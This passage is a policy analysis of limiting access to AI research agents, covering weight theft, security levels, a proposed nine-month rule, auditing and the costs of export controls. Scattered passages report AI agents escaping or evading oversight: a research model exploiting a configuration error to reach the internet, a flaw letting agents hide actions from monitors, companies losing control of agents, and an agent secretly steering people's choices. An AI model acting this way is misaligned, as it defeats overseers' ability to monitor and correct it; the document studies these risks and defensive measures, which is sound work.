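The incident also suggests how long a developer might take to notice a theft. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents were probably responsible. A thief could copy a terabyte in a week at about 13 megabits a second. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, the thief could copy only about 8% of an uncompressed terabyte file in a week, but could copy all of it if the weights had been compressed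 16 times. A company might notice the theft of its own weights sooner than an attack on somebody else, though it would be unwise to count on it.

### Research ability as a reason for more security

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, propose that security requirements depend on what AI agents can do. Once agents could rapidly improve AI systems to the point of catastrophic abilities with little human help, they argue, the developer should be able to stop both highly resourced attackers and the agents themselves from stealing the weights. They expect this level of security to take years of work.

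The leading companies had similar rules in their 2025 frameworks, though they revise these documents often:

- **Google DeepMind** recommended security at about RAND's SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and about SL4 for one that can automate the work of a whole research team.
- **OpenAI** required its "High" security controls for a model as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career research engineer. At the next threshold, fully automated AI research, it would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards and security.
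- **Anthropic** required protection against most non-state thieves once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. If AI dramatically accelerated progress, it would need security intended to stop states as well.

These thresholds are no longer remote. In OpenAI's internal poll, nearly everyone chose the company's newest model over a mid-career engineer with an older model, a comparison close to OpenAI's own test. Anthropic says it has already met its current threshold.

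It is much harder to tell whether security has kept up. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put its protections against non-state thieves in place for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and the company didn't claim it could stop the most capable states. Fist and colleagues, writing for a think tank and without an audit, judge that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5 and that AI companies can't currently prevent the theft of their weights. Companies have a good reason to keep the details private, since a full account of their defences would help a thief.

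### Whether refusing access encourages theft

One objection to access limits is that they give the people they exclude a stronger motive to steal model weights. While the Beijing laboratory can rent Fable 5 through its front company, it would gain mainly privacy and freedom from filters by stealing the weights. If Anthropic closes the account, theft would also give the laboratory a model perhaps six to eight months ahead of anything else it can get. The motive grows as agents get better at research. Fist and colleagues expect foreign adversaries to make theft a priority if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use the stolen model to train their own.

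A state that can rent a model may still want its weights, because the supplier can cut off access at any time. RAND also notes that states maintain hacking tools and staff for many operations, so one more attack costs them relatively little. Refusing access therefore strengthens an existing motive to steal the weights, but nobody has measured by how much.

Developers can reply that they can tighten security as the motive for theft grows. How well this works depends on whom else they serve. A developer that keeps a model entirely for internal use can put it on an isolated network like the one in the SL5 draft. If it refuses only the Beijing laboratory and sells to everyone else, the laboratory has more reason to steal the weights, which remain on internet-connected servers. RAND didn't think ordinary commercial products could defend such a system against a determined and capable state. The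 best protection against theft may therefore require withholding the model from honest customers too, which would leave its developer as the only user of the best research agent.

The motive to steal weights can also grow faster than security improves, because the strongest defences take years to build. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029.

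Recommendation 19 of the Institute for Progress paper by Fist and colleagues is that the Defense Department (which the paper calls the Department of War), intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres start work early by agreeing on guidelines for protecting weights. They would also build a prototype SL4 or SL5 data centre in a government facility. Companies could move especially sensitive weights there in an emergency. They could also use it to test dangerous models with less risk of escape.

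Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a small centre of this kind would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. RAND is more optimistic in that work than in its 2024 report, and is highly confident that such a centre could keep weights safe for five years using existing chips, without any fundamental research breakthroughs. However, the estimate is for a centre that runs finished models, which is easier to isolate than a company's whole research operation. The centre would also protect only the copies inside it. If Anthropic moved a model there but kept selling access to it from ordinary data centres, the Beijing laboratory could try to steal it from those instead.

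## The developers' own use of research agents

The companies that build the best research agents are probably also their heaviest users. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are one sign of this. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

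Limits on customers don't apply to the developers' own use of research agents. An Anthropic researcher doesn't have to prove who owns her employer before she sets agents to work on a pretraining pipeline, and Anthropic has no reason to apply its AI-development filter to its own staff. The fifth premise, that the limits also bind the suppliers, is therefore false for every customer check and filter that developers have adopted. Although these measures can exclude outsiders, they can't control the pace of AI research.

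The Commerce Department's June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not its American staff. It lasted 18 days, but it showed that a government can decide who inside a company may use a model.

### Using a model before customers can

Staff also get new models before customers do. On 7 August, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including for purposes other than training and testing (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), which implies some internal use by then. Customers got the model on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), at least 27 days after staff did. OpenAI had paused much of its own work with Astra for part of that time.

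The wait was longer for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the model by 10 April, when it revised a published assessment of the model's risks, but offered it only to selected organisations. Ordinary customers first got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

A head start of one or two months adds to the longer lag of open models. If open models take six to eight months after a release to match a frontier model on agent work, an outsider who depends on them gets an agent as good as Mythos Preview eight to ten months after Anthropic's staff did.

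### How the gap could concentrate power

Some people fear that limits on outsiders would make a few companies dangerously powerful. Their argument has four premises:

1. Research agents speed up AI research.
2. Developers refuse outsiders the best agents, at least for AI research.
3. The developers' models therefore improve faster than anyone else's, which gives the developers better agents still.
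4. A company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's gains power that nobody can check.

Decent evidence supports the first premise, though METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic could be much too high or too low. The second premise is only partly true so far. Anthropic restricted AI development on Fable 5, but OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary customers, and both companies need the revenue. That could change if a company came to think its agents were worth more in its own research than on the market.

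How fast the gap grows depends on how much outsiders can speed up their work with the agents still available to them. If agents make a developer 2 times as fast and an outsider 1.8 times as fast, the outsider falls behind each year by 2.4 months of work at the speed before agents. If the outsider is only 1.2 times as fast, it falls 9.6 months behind each year. Better agents would then speed up the developer further. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself".

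Outsiders also learn from the leaders through published models, distillation and employees who change jobs, and this has so far kept them fairly close. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models grew by only a month between its two studies. But that estimate wouldn't reflect a gap opening between the models that companies keep for internal use and all other models.

The fourth premise is the most speculative, as Fist and colleagues acknowledge. They point to companies that used an imbalance of power to do great harm. The Dutch East India Company got its nutmeg monopoly in the 17th century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands, and the United Fruit Company orchestrated a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. The comparison is loose because both companies had soldiers or a friendly government behind them.

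Letting more people use the best agents is the obvious remedy, but it would also give less careful developers access to them. Clymer and colleagues argue that coordination on safety gets harder with each developer that reaches the frontier, and that a leaked research agent could keep improving itself. They accept that spreading AI more widely might strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They still favour caution once agents can quickly gain the abilities needed for attacks that could kill tens of millions of people, until society has shown it can withstand them.

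This reply works best if the leading developers are careful. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026 in which companies temporarily lost control of their agents. All the incidents began with models in internal use, and together they involved all the leading companies. A laboratory that Anthropic refuses to serve might do worse and tell nobody, so these incidents are not an argument for serving it. But refusing outsiders leaves agents running at the companies where the known accidents happened. Limiting the leading developers' own use of agents would help with both worries, because the leaders would pull ahead more slowly and nobody new would get an agent.

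### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed the most direct limit of this kind in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August 2026. Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under this rule, for example, Anthropic's researchers could have used Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, in early December, but not Mythos 5.2. They could still have done research themselves, and the company could have trained new models and sold them immediately.

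The group calls nine months its best guess. A variant would base the limit on a model's capability score instead of its age. Other options in the proposal are a temporary halt to frontier training, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a ceiling on assessed risk.

An age limit weakens the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and it does so more when progress is fast. Under a nine-month limit, if some ability doubles every nine months, the permitted agent has half the ability of the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the permitted agent has an eighth. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control therefore have less reason to object, since on their view the rule would slow developers only a little.

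The rule would also reverse the usual order of release. Customers could use a new model for most purposes months before it was allowed to help with AI research, so the public and the government would learn what it can do before it helped build a successor. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap". The developer would have the same nine months to find out whether the model has hidden aims before the model could pass them on to a successor.

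The group would prefer a well-run ceiling on risk to this policy. A ceiling could slow companies most at the most dangerous stage and reward them for choosing safer methods. But somebody would have to judge the risk, and companies would lobby the judges. Checking a model's age only requires looking up a date in a log.

### Deciding what counts as AI research

Auditors could easily check the date, but they would also have the harder job of looking at what a newer model was doing and deciding whether it was assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible "with some iteration".

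An auditor inside the company has much more information than the filter Anthropic applies to customers. The filter receives 40 lines of networking code with the variables renamed. An auditor can look up who assigned the task, which project the code belongs to and which training run it repaired. Some cases would still be hard to classify. An agent that makes the company's servers answer customers faster may also make its experiments cheaper, and an agent that summarises new papers for a researcher is assisting AI research in a small way.

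*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes how such auditing could work. Inspectors would sit in the company's offices, question its staff and have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. To enforce a limit on autonomous AI research, the inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether each one is improving a model. They could also limit how long agents work unattended and stop agents from starting training runs.

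Companies would object that inspectors could leak their secrets, especially if some were Chinese, as Choussat and Khoja propose for an agreement between the two countries. Choussat and Khoja answer that a state can already steal these secrets easily. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade a company that is spending heavily to make them harder to steal.

The number of transcripts is a practical problem for auditors. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. An auditor who read one a minute for a 40-hour week would get through 2,400. If one transcript in a thousand broke the rule, a random sample of that size would have a 91% chance of including at least one violation. If only one in a million did, the chance would be 0.2%. Auditors could therefore catch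 a company that ignored the rule but would probably miss a few engineers who cheated. That may be good enough for pacing, because one in a million is only 50 to 100 forbidden transcripts a week, which wouldn't speed up a company's research much.

The sample is reliable only if the logs are complete, though. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups, which hadn't verified the fixes, that it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

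Ideally, the rule would have exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring. A company can't test a new model without running it, and an old model may not be good enough to monitor a new one. But an exception for safety research invites abuse, since much of that work also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing safety research only on a set share of the company's computing power and requiring the company to publish the results. A company that used this share to improve its models would then also be helping its competitors. If exceptions still made the rule too complicated or too easy to game, the group would drop them.

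A rule for American companies would end Anthropic's advantage in agents over the Beijing laboratory, though Anthropic would still have more chips. With GLM-5.3, the laboratory already has an agent six to eight months behind the frontier, about as good as the one Anthropic's researchers would be allowed to use. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they depend on copying American models and methods. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If China came close, the US could lift the rule.

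A similar problem would arise domestically if the rule bound only the large developers. A start-up could rent the newest model and do AI research with a better agent than the model's developer was allowed to use. A developer could also pay the start-up to do research on its behalf. To prevent this, the government would have to apply the rule to customers as well, which would require something like Anthropic's filter and lead to the same mistakes.

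### Safeguards that leave the agents in place

Other proposals would let developers use any agent they like but supervise it more closely. Clymer and colleagues want two safeguards in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point where giving up the agents would hurt the company more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI's researchers may be close to that point, since they valued their agents at 40% of their team's headcount.

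By then, the developer's staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it considers them safe, without relying on AI to judge the safety evidence unless they have strong reasons to trust the AI's judgment. The developer should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved. If it finds one, it should restrict the agent's access and, if necessary, shut it down. Staff could lose the use of an agent this way, but only after it had behaved suspiciously.

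Clymer and colleagues want companies to have strong protection against weight theft at the later stage, and they add a duty to tell the home government quickly about catastrophic risks, including those from models that the company uses only internally. They describe both stages as aids to discussion, and nothing would force a company to act when it reaches them.

Pistillo and colleagues concentrate on disclosure. They want the US government to set a standard for what companies report about their agents, including:

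- **Missed flaws.** The company would plant faults in its agents' work, such as a hidden back door in some code, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.
- **Time to a fix.** In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the run.
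- **Freedom to act.** The company would report how independently agents work on each kind of task and how much computing power they can spend without approval.
- **Decisions reserved for people.** The company would list the decisions that agents may not make, report any that they made anyway, and test how often people reject deliberately bad proposals. In one trial, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour 86% of the time.

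A single incident could also overwhelm reviewers. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, 5,000 flags from one incident would take them nearly two years, though they would presumably work faster in that case.

A company could meet this whole standard while running a million agents. The list of reserved decisions limits what agents may decide, and the standard's other requirements only give the government information. But a government can hardly limit the share of a company's research that agents do without knowing what that share is.

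### The letter, the pledges and the pauses

"Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from AI company employees, had 1,386 signatures by November and was endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic. It was easy to endorse because it sets no limit itself. Fist and colleagues complain that "pacing" could mean almost any policy. They propose that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. Companies that exceeded that level would face incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers or making the research safer.

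In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. Six METR employees are taking part, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They can't see user data, legal material or the design of the models. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance.

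Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which is less obviously independent. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie in an open letter.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his colleagues work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

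All of this is voluntary, and publishing a finding doesn't take an agent away from anyone. But enforcing a nine-month rule would require people with employee-like access to logs and staff, so the pledges may make such a rule more practical.

Pauses are the only step so far that has actually kept developers from using their agents, and some of them did not even do that. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's control of it, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls. OpenAI made no such general promise in the summer but stopped several kinds of work:

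| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Did staff lose agents? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to an unreleased model built for long tasks | Yes, that model | OpenAI restored limited access |
| From July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Yes, many research agents | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter security |
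| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Not directly | Smaller-scale training resumed first |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not directly | OpenAI restarted the run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Yes | Both resumed |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff had seen the long-task model fail in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the August restart and says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on how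 the pause ended.

Halting a training run delays the next model but leaves staff free to use the current one for everything else. The September pause affected both training and staff use of the current model, so it came closer to pacing than any of the other steps. It lasted 11 days, or about 3% of a year, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

OpenAI replaced the pauses with lasting controls on what agents can access. It cut its research environments off from the internet, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Monitoring slows research a little. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a fixed number of chips would run about 17% fewer agents. OpenAI could make up for this by buying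 more chips.

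## How much delay restricted access buys, and what it costs

A closed account or a nine-month rule still leaves people with older research agents, so the delay depends on how much less those agents speed up research than newer ones do.

### An illustrative model

The model below is a rough illustration, not a forecast. Call the leading developers' staff insiders, and let *L* be the number of months before an outsider has an agent as good as theirs. The outsider will use whichever way around the restriction is fastest:

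*L* = the shortest of the lags for open weights, distillation, theft and independent training

Blocking a slower route doesn't change *L*. If an open model is six months behind the frontier and a distilled model would be eight months behind, preventing all distillation adds no delay, unless the open model's developer also relied on distillation.

Let *u* be the insiders' uplift, the factor by which agents speed up their research. A laboratory without agents works at a speed of 1, so agents add *u* − 1. If this gain doubles every *D* months, an agent from *L* months ago adds 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as much as today's:

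outsider's speed = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

The best available guess for *D* comes from an August 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, about three and a half doublings, or one every two months. The second survey asked about Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose 5 months as his median, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. He put the current uplift at 2.

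With *D* at 5 months, outsiders get 57% of the insiders' gain if they lag by four months and 33% if they lag by eight. If insiders work at twice their old speed, outsiders work at 1.57 or 1.33 times theirs. By the same formula, insiders allowed to use only nine-month-old models in their research would keep 29% of the gain and work at 1.29 times their old speed.

| Doubling time of the gain | Outsiders 4 months behind | Outsiders 8 months behind | Insiders with 9-month-old models |
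|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 45% (1.45 times) | 21% (1.21 times) | 17% (1.17 times) |
| 5 months | 57% (1.57 times) | 33% (1.33 times) | 29% (1.29 times) |
| 12 months | 79% (1.79 times) | 63% (1.63 times) | 59% (1.59 times) |
| Growth stopped long ago | 100% (2 times) | 100% (2 times) | 100% (2 times) |

A project that would take 12 months without agents takes insiders 6 months, assuming that nobody's speed changes along the way. If *D* is 5 months, outsiders finish in 7.6 months if they are four months behind and in 9 months if they are eight months behind. Restricted access therefore delays them by 1.6 to 3 months relative to insiders. If *D* is 12 months, the delay falls to between 0.7 and 1.4 months.

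Paying customers are also slightly behind, because staff get new models first. A customer that waited a month for each one would finish in 6.4 months, so closing its account would delay it by 1.2 to 2.6 months. Theft could reduce that delay to almost nothing, because a laboratory that stole each new model a month after staff began using it would work as fast as the paying customer.

Under the nine-month rule, the insiders' own project would take 9.3 months instead of 6. Refusing outsiders, however completely, leaves it at 6.

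The same lag matters more as agents improve. Kokotajlo's simple forecast runs until coding uplift reaches 20, roughly the point where he thinks a company would rather fire all its programmers than give up AI. If uplift in research as a whole reached 20, outsiders eight months behind would work at 7.3 times their old speed, up from 1.33 times. But insiders would then be 2.7 times as fast as outsiders, up from 1.5 times.

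Uplift may also stop growing. Fist and colleagues note that a shortage of data could limit progress, or that gains on tasks with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. They add that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. If growth stopped today, outsiders eight months behind would have 57% of the insiders' gain in four months and all of it in eight, so the delay from restricted access would not grow beyond eight months.

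### What the model leaves out

Kokotajlo's figures are for coding, which is only part of research. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. If this overall gain grows more slowly than the gain in coding, the 12-month row may be closer to the truth than the 5-month one.

The surveys behind the fast estimate are also weak evidence. The first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. The second is a different kind of average from a later survey. The forecasters suspect that staff overestimate their speed-up, though a constant bias would affect the estimated doubling time less than the estimated speed-up itself.

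The formula compares each laboratory with its own past, so it doesn't account for differences in chips and staff between laboratories. A laboratory that was half as productive as Anthropic before agents, and now works at 1.57 times its old speed, is still slower than Anthropic was without agents. The AI Futures Project thinks 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, though it isn't confident in the figure.

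Insiders can run more agents as well as better ones. Suppose each attempt at a research problem has a 5% chance of producing something useful. A laboratory that can make ten attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success, and one that can make a hundred has a 99% chance. So insiders with the most chips gain more from the same agent, provided they have enough chips left for the experiments.

These omissions mostly make the outsiders' position look better than it is. But repeating a discovery is easier than making it. An outsider who knows that a training method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it, and may keep up while doing much less research.

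### Whether followers need a leader

If outsiders keep up mainly by copying the leaders, limiting the leaders would slow the outsiders too. The AI Futures Project relies on this argument in its case for limiting the pace of American companies even without China's agreement.

The group's estimates imply that this dependence is large. Without a leader to copy, China would need about a year to cover a gap of four to eight months, so its developers would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their usual pace.

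The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, also thinks that Chinese laboratories almost certainly closed much of the gap through distillation. This is less certain for DeepSeek, at least during that campaign, because Lambert estimates that it obtained little data from Claude. The followers also depend on American research methods, which they can learn from papers and former employees without querying an American model.

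The AI Futures Project also argues that if American companies race ahead with poor security, China could steal their best models almost as soon as they have them. Slower progress would give the companies time to improve security. If they used it for that, they might have a larger lead by the time models become much more dangerous. But the group thinks that if China didn't slow down too, an American slowdown could gain a year or so at most.

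Copying is a much stronger argument for pacing than for exclusion, because when leaders slow down, there is less for anyone to copy by any route. If they only close accounts, they will keep making discoveries, and some will leak.

### What people build when they are refused

Refusing access also gives outsiders a reason to stop depending on the leaders. The US government acted on this concern in 2025 when it relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that tight controls would only give the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei (Reiners 2026, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*).

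Something similar may have happened with models since June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites several reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. In the US, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic's limits on AI research had motivated his peers who build open models. But motivation doesn't necessarily lead to better models, and Chinese companies were publishing strong ones long before June.

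On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. So the order can't have caused the package, but it gave the package's supporters a vivid example. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, names the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Dutch leader Geert Wilders among the politicians who renewed calls for AI sovereignty, meaning domestic control of the technology.

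In November the EU's leaders held their first summit on AI, in Dublin. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) links European unease about American technology to the June cut-off. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment and promised to propose a way to finance it. The EU is also raising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

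Europeans disagree about whether to build frontier models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned that Europe would get "second tier export versions" if it didn't build its own (ITPro, *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*). In a speech at a Berlin summit, he said export controls could keep the next generation of both American and Chinese models out of Europe (Rhein-Zeitung, *Digitalgipfel*). Mistral would benefit from the spending he recommends.

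*Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* (Digital Magazin, 2026) reports that Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, called the attempt to build a competitive frontier laboratory "very wishful thinking". Junestrand also has a commercial interest, since his company stands to gain from spending on applications. Von der Leyen has said that Europe can get the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to a different conclusion, that Europe should pay almost any price to keep access to American models.

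Building a substitute would take far longer than the lags in the model. One of the Commission's proposed laws is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years. Until then, a European company that loses Claude is more likely to download a Chinese model. Reiners thinks Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may prove irresistible because they are cheap and no American official can switch them off.

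A European substitute would mainly weaken Washington's power to refuse Europe's researchers access later. It wouldn't make them faster, since they can already rent the best agents. Refusing a friendly customer over a minor danger may encourage such a substitute, and so use up leverage that would be more useful once agents are better.

A European model could also help outsiders that the US is much more concerned to exclude. If Mistral published a model better than GLM-5.3, the Beijing laboratory could download it. Mistral is currently behind both its Chinese and American rivals, so refusing access to allies has not yet had this effect, though it could.

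### Who pays

The June order imposed costs without much slowing AI research abroad. Officials issued it because they were worried about hacking, not to slow research. Epoch AI's index rated GPT-5.5 Pro level with Fable 5 that month, so a foreign laboratory that switched to GPT-5.5 Pro would have lost almost nothing. If agents double a laboratory's research speed (an uplift of 2), even one that lost every agent for all 18 days would have kept working at half its usual speed and fallen only about nine days behind.

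The shutdown harmed customers first. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Losing a model after a year, once a hospital had built its systems around it, would be much worse.

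Contracts usually leave customers with that risk. Solicitors Journal describes a review of AI companies' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Many suppliers can suspend a service when the law requires it. The terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier doesn't have to provide the service, but the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but small ones have to keep a second supplier ready and pay for the extra engineering.

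Such an order is also hard to plan for. The Commerce Department can impose new licence requirements by writing to a single company, which makes the rules prone to sudden change and reversal, according to Mondaq's legal analysis.

Allied governments lost some of their confidence in American supply, and the US lost some influence with them. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the US government was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of hacking. Around the same time, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. According to Reiners, the EU's top digital official went to Washington to sign the declaration and asked mainly for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but returned without even an informal promise.

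Reiners nevertheless thinks Europe's fears are overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response, made with the only legal tool available, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. If he is right about Washington's intentions, the US would give up little by guaranteeing access. But a binding guarantee would also stop the US from refusing an ally for a better reason, such as evidence that the ally was passing models on to China.

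Developers lose sales and trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that orders like June's could recur and seriously harm its reputation. Anthropic also mentioned possible "material revenue losses", but tied them to the federal government's actions in February.

The sales Anthropic lost in June were probably small for a company of its size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If the shutdown had cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue for 18 days, it would have lost about $23 million.

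Routine safeguards may have hurt Anthropic more. Thezvi considers 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and his explanations include stronger competition from OpenAI and problems with the data retention Anthropic requires for Fable 5.

Future rules could also shrink the market. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) finds warnings in the prospectus that the US might restrict service to customers linked to China, and that Beijing might retaliate by limiting access to American models. Anthropic already refuses Chinese-controlled companies, so a rule covering only those companies would cost it little. A wider definition of "linked" could exclude customers who are not involved in Chinese AI research, and Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss.

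Limits on AI research reduce outside study of frontier models, in addition to the harm filters do to individual safety projects. Lambert accepts that Anthropic's filter affected few users, but thinks those users matter because they spread understanding of AI beyond a few companies. If they can't work with the best models, the public has to rely more on what developers report about themselves.

Pacing would put more of the burden on the leading developers. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's prospectus claims the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A pacing rule for every American developer would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not Chinese ones.

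Restricting access would also delay benefits to the public. Fist and colleagues expect more advanced AI to bring economic growth and perhaps cures for diseases. They also see great value in spreading the abilities that models already have, and companies could use chips they no longer needed for research to do this. Under a nine-month rule, a hospital could still use the newest model for its patients, but it would wait longer for the next one.
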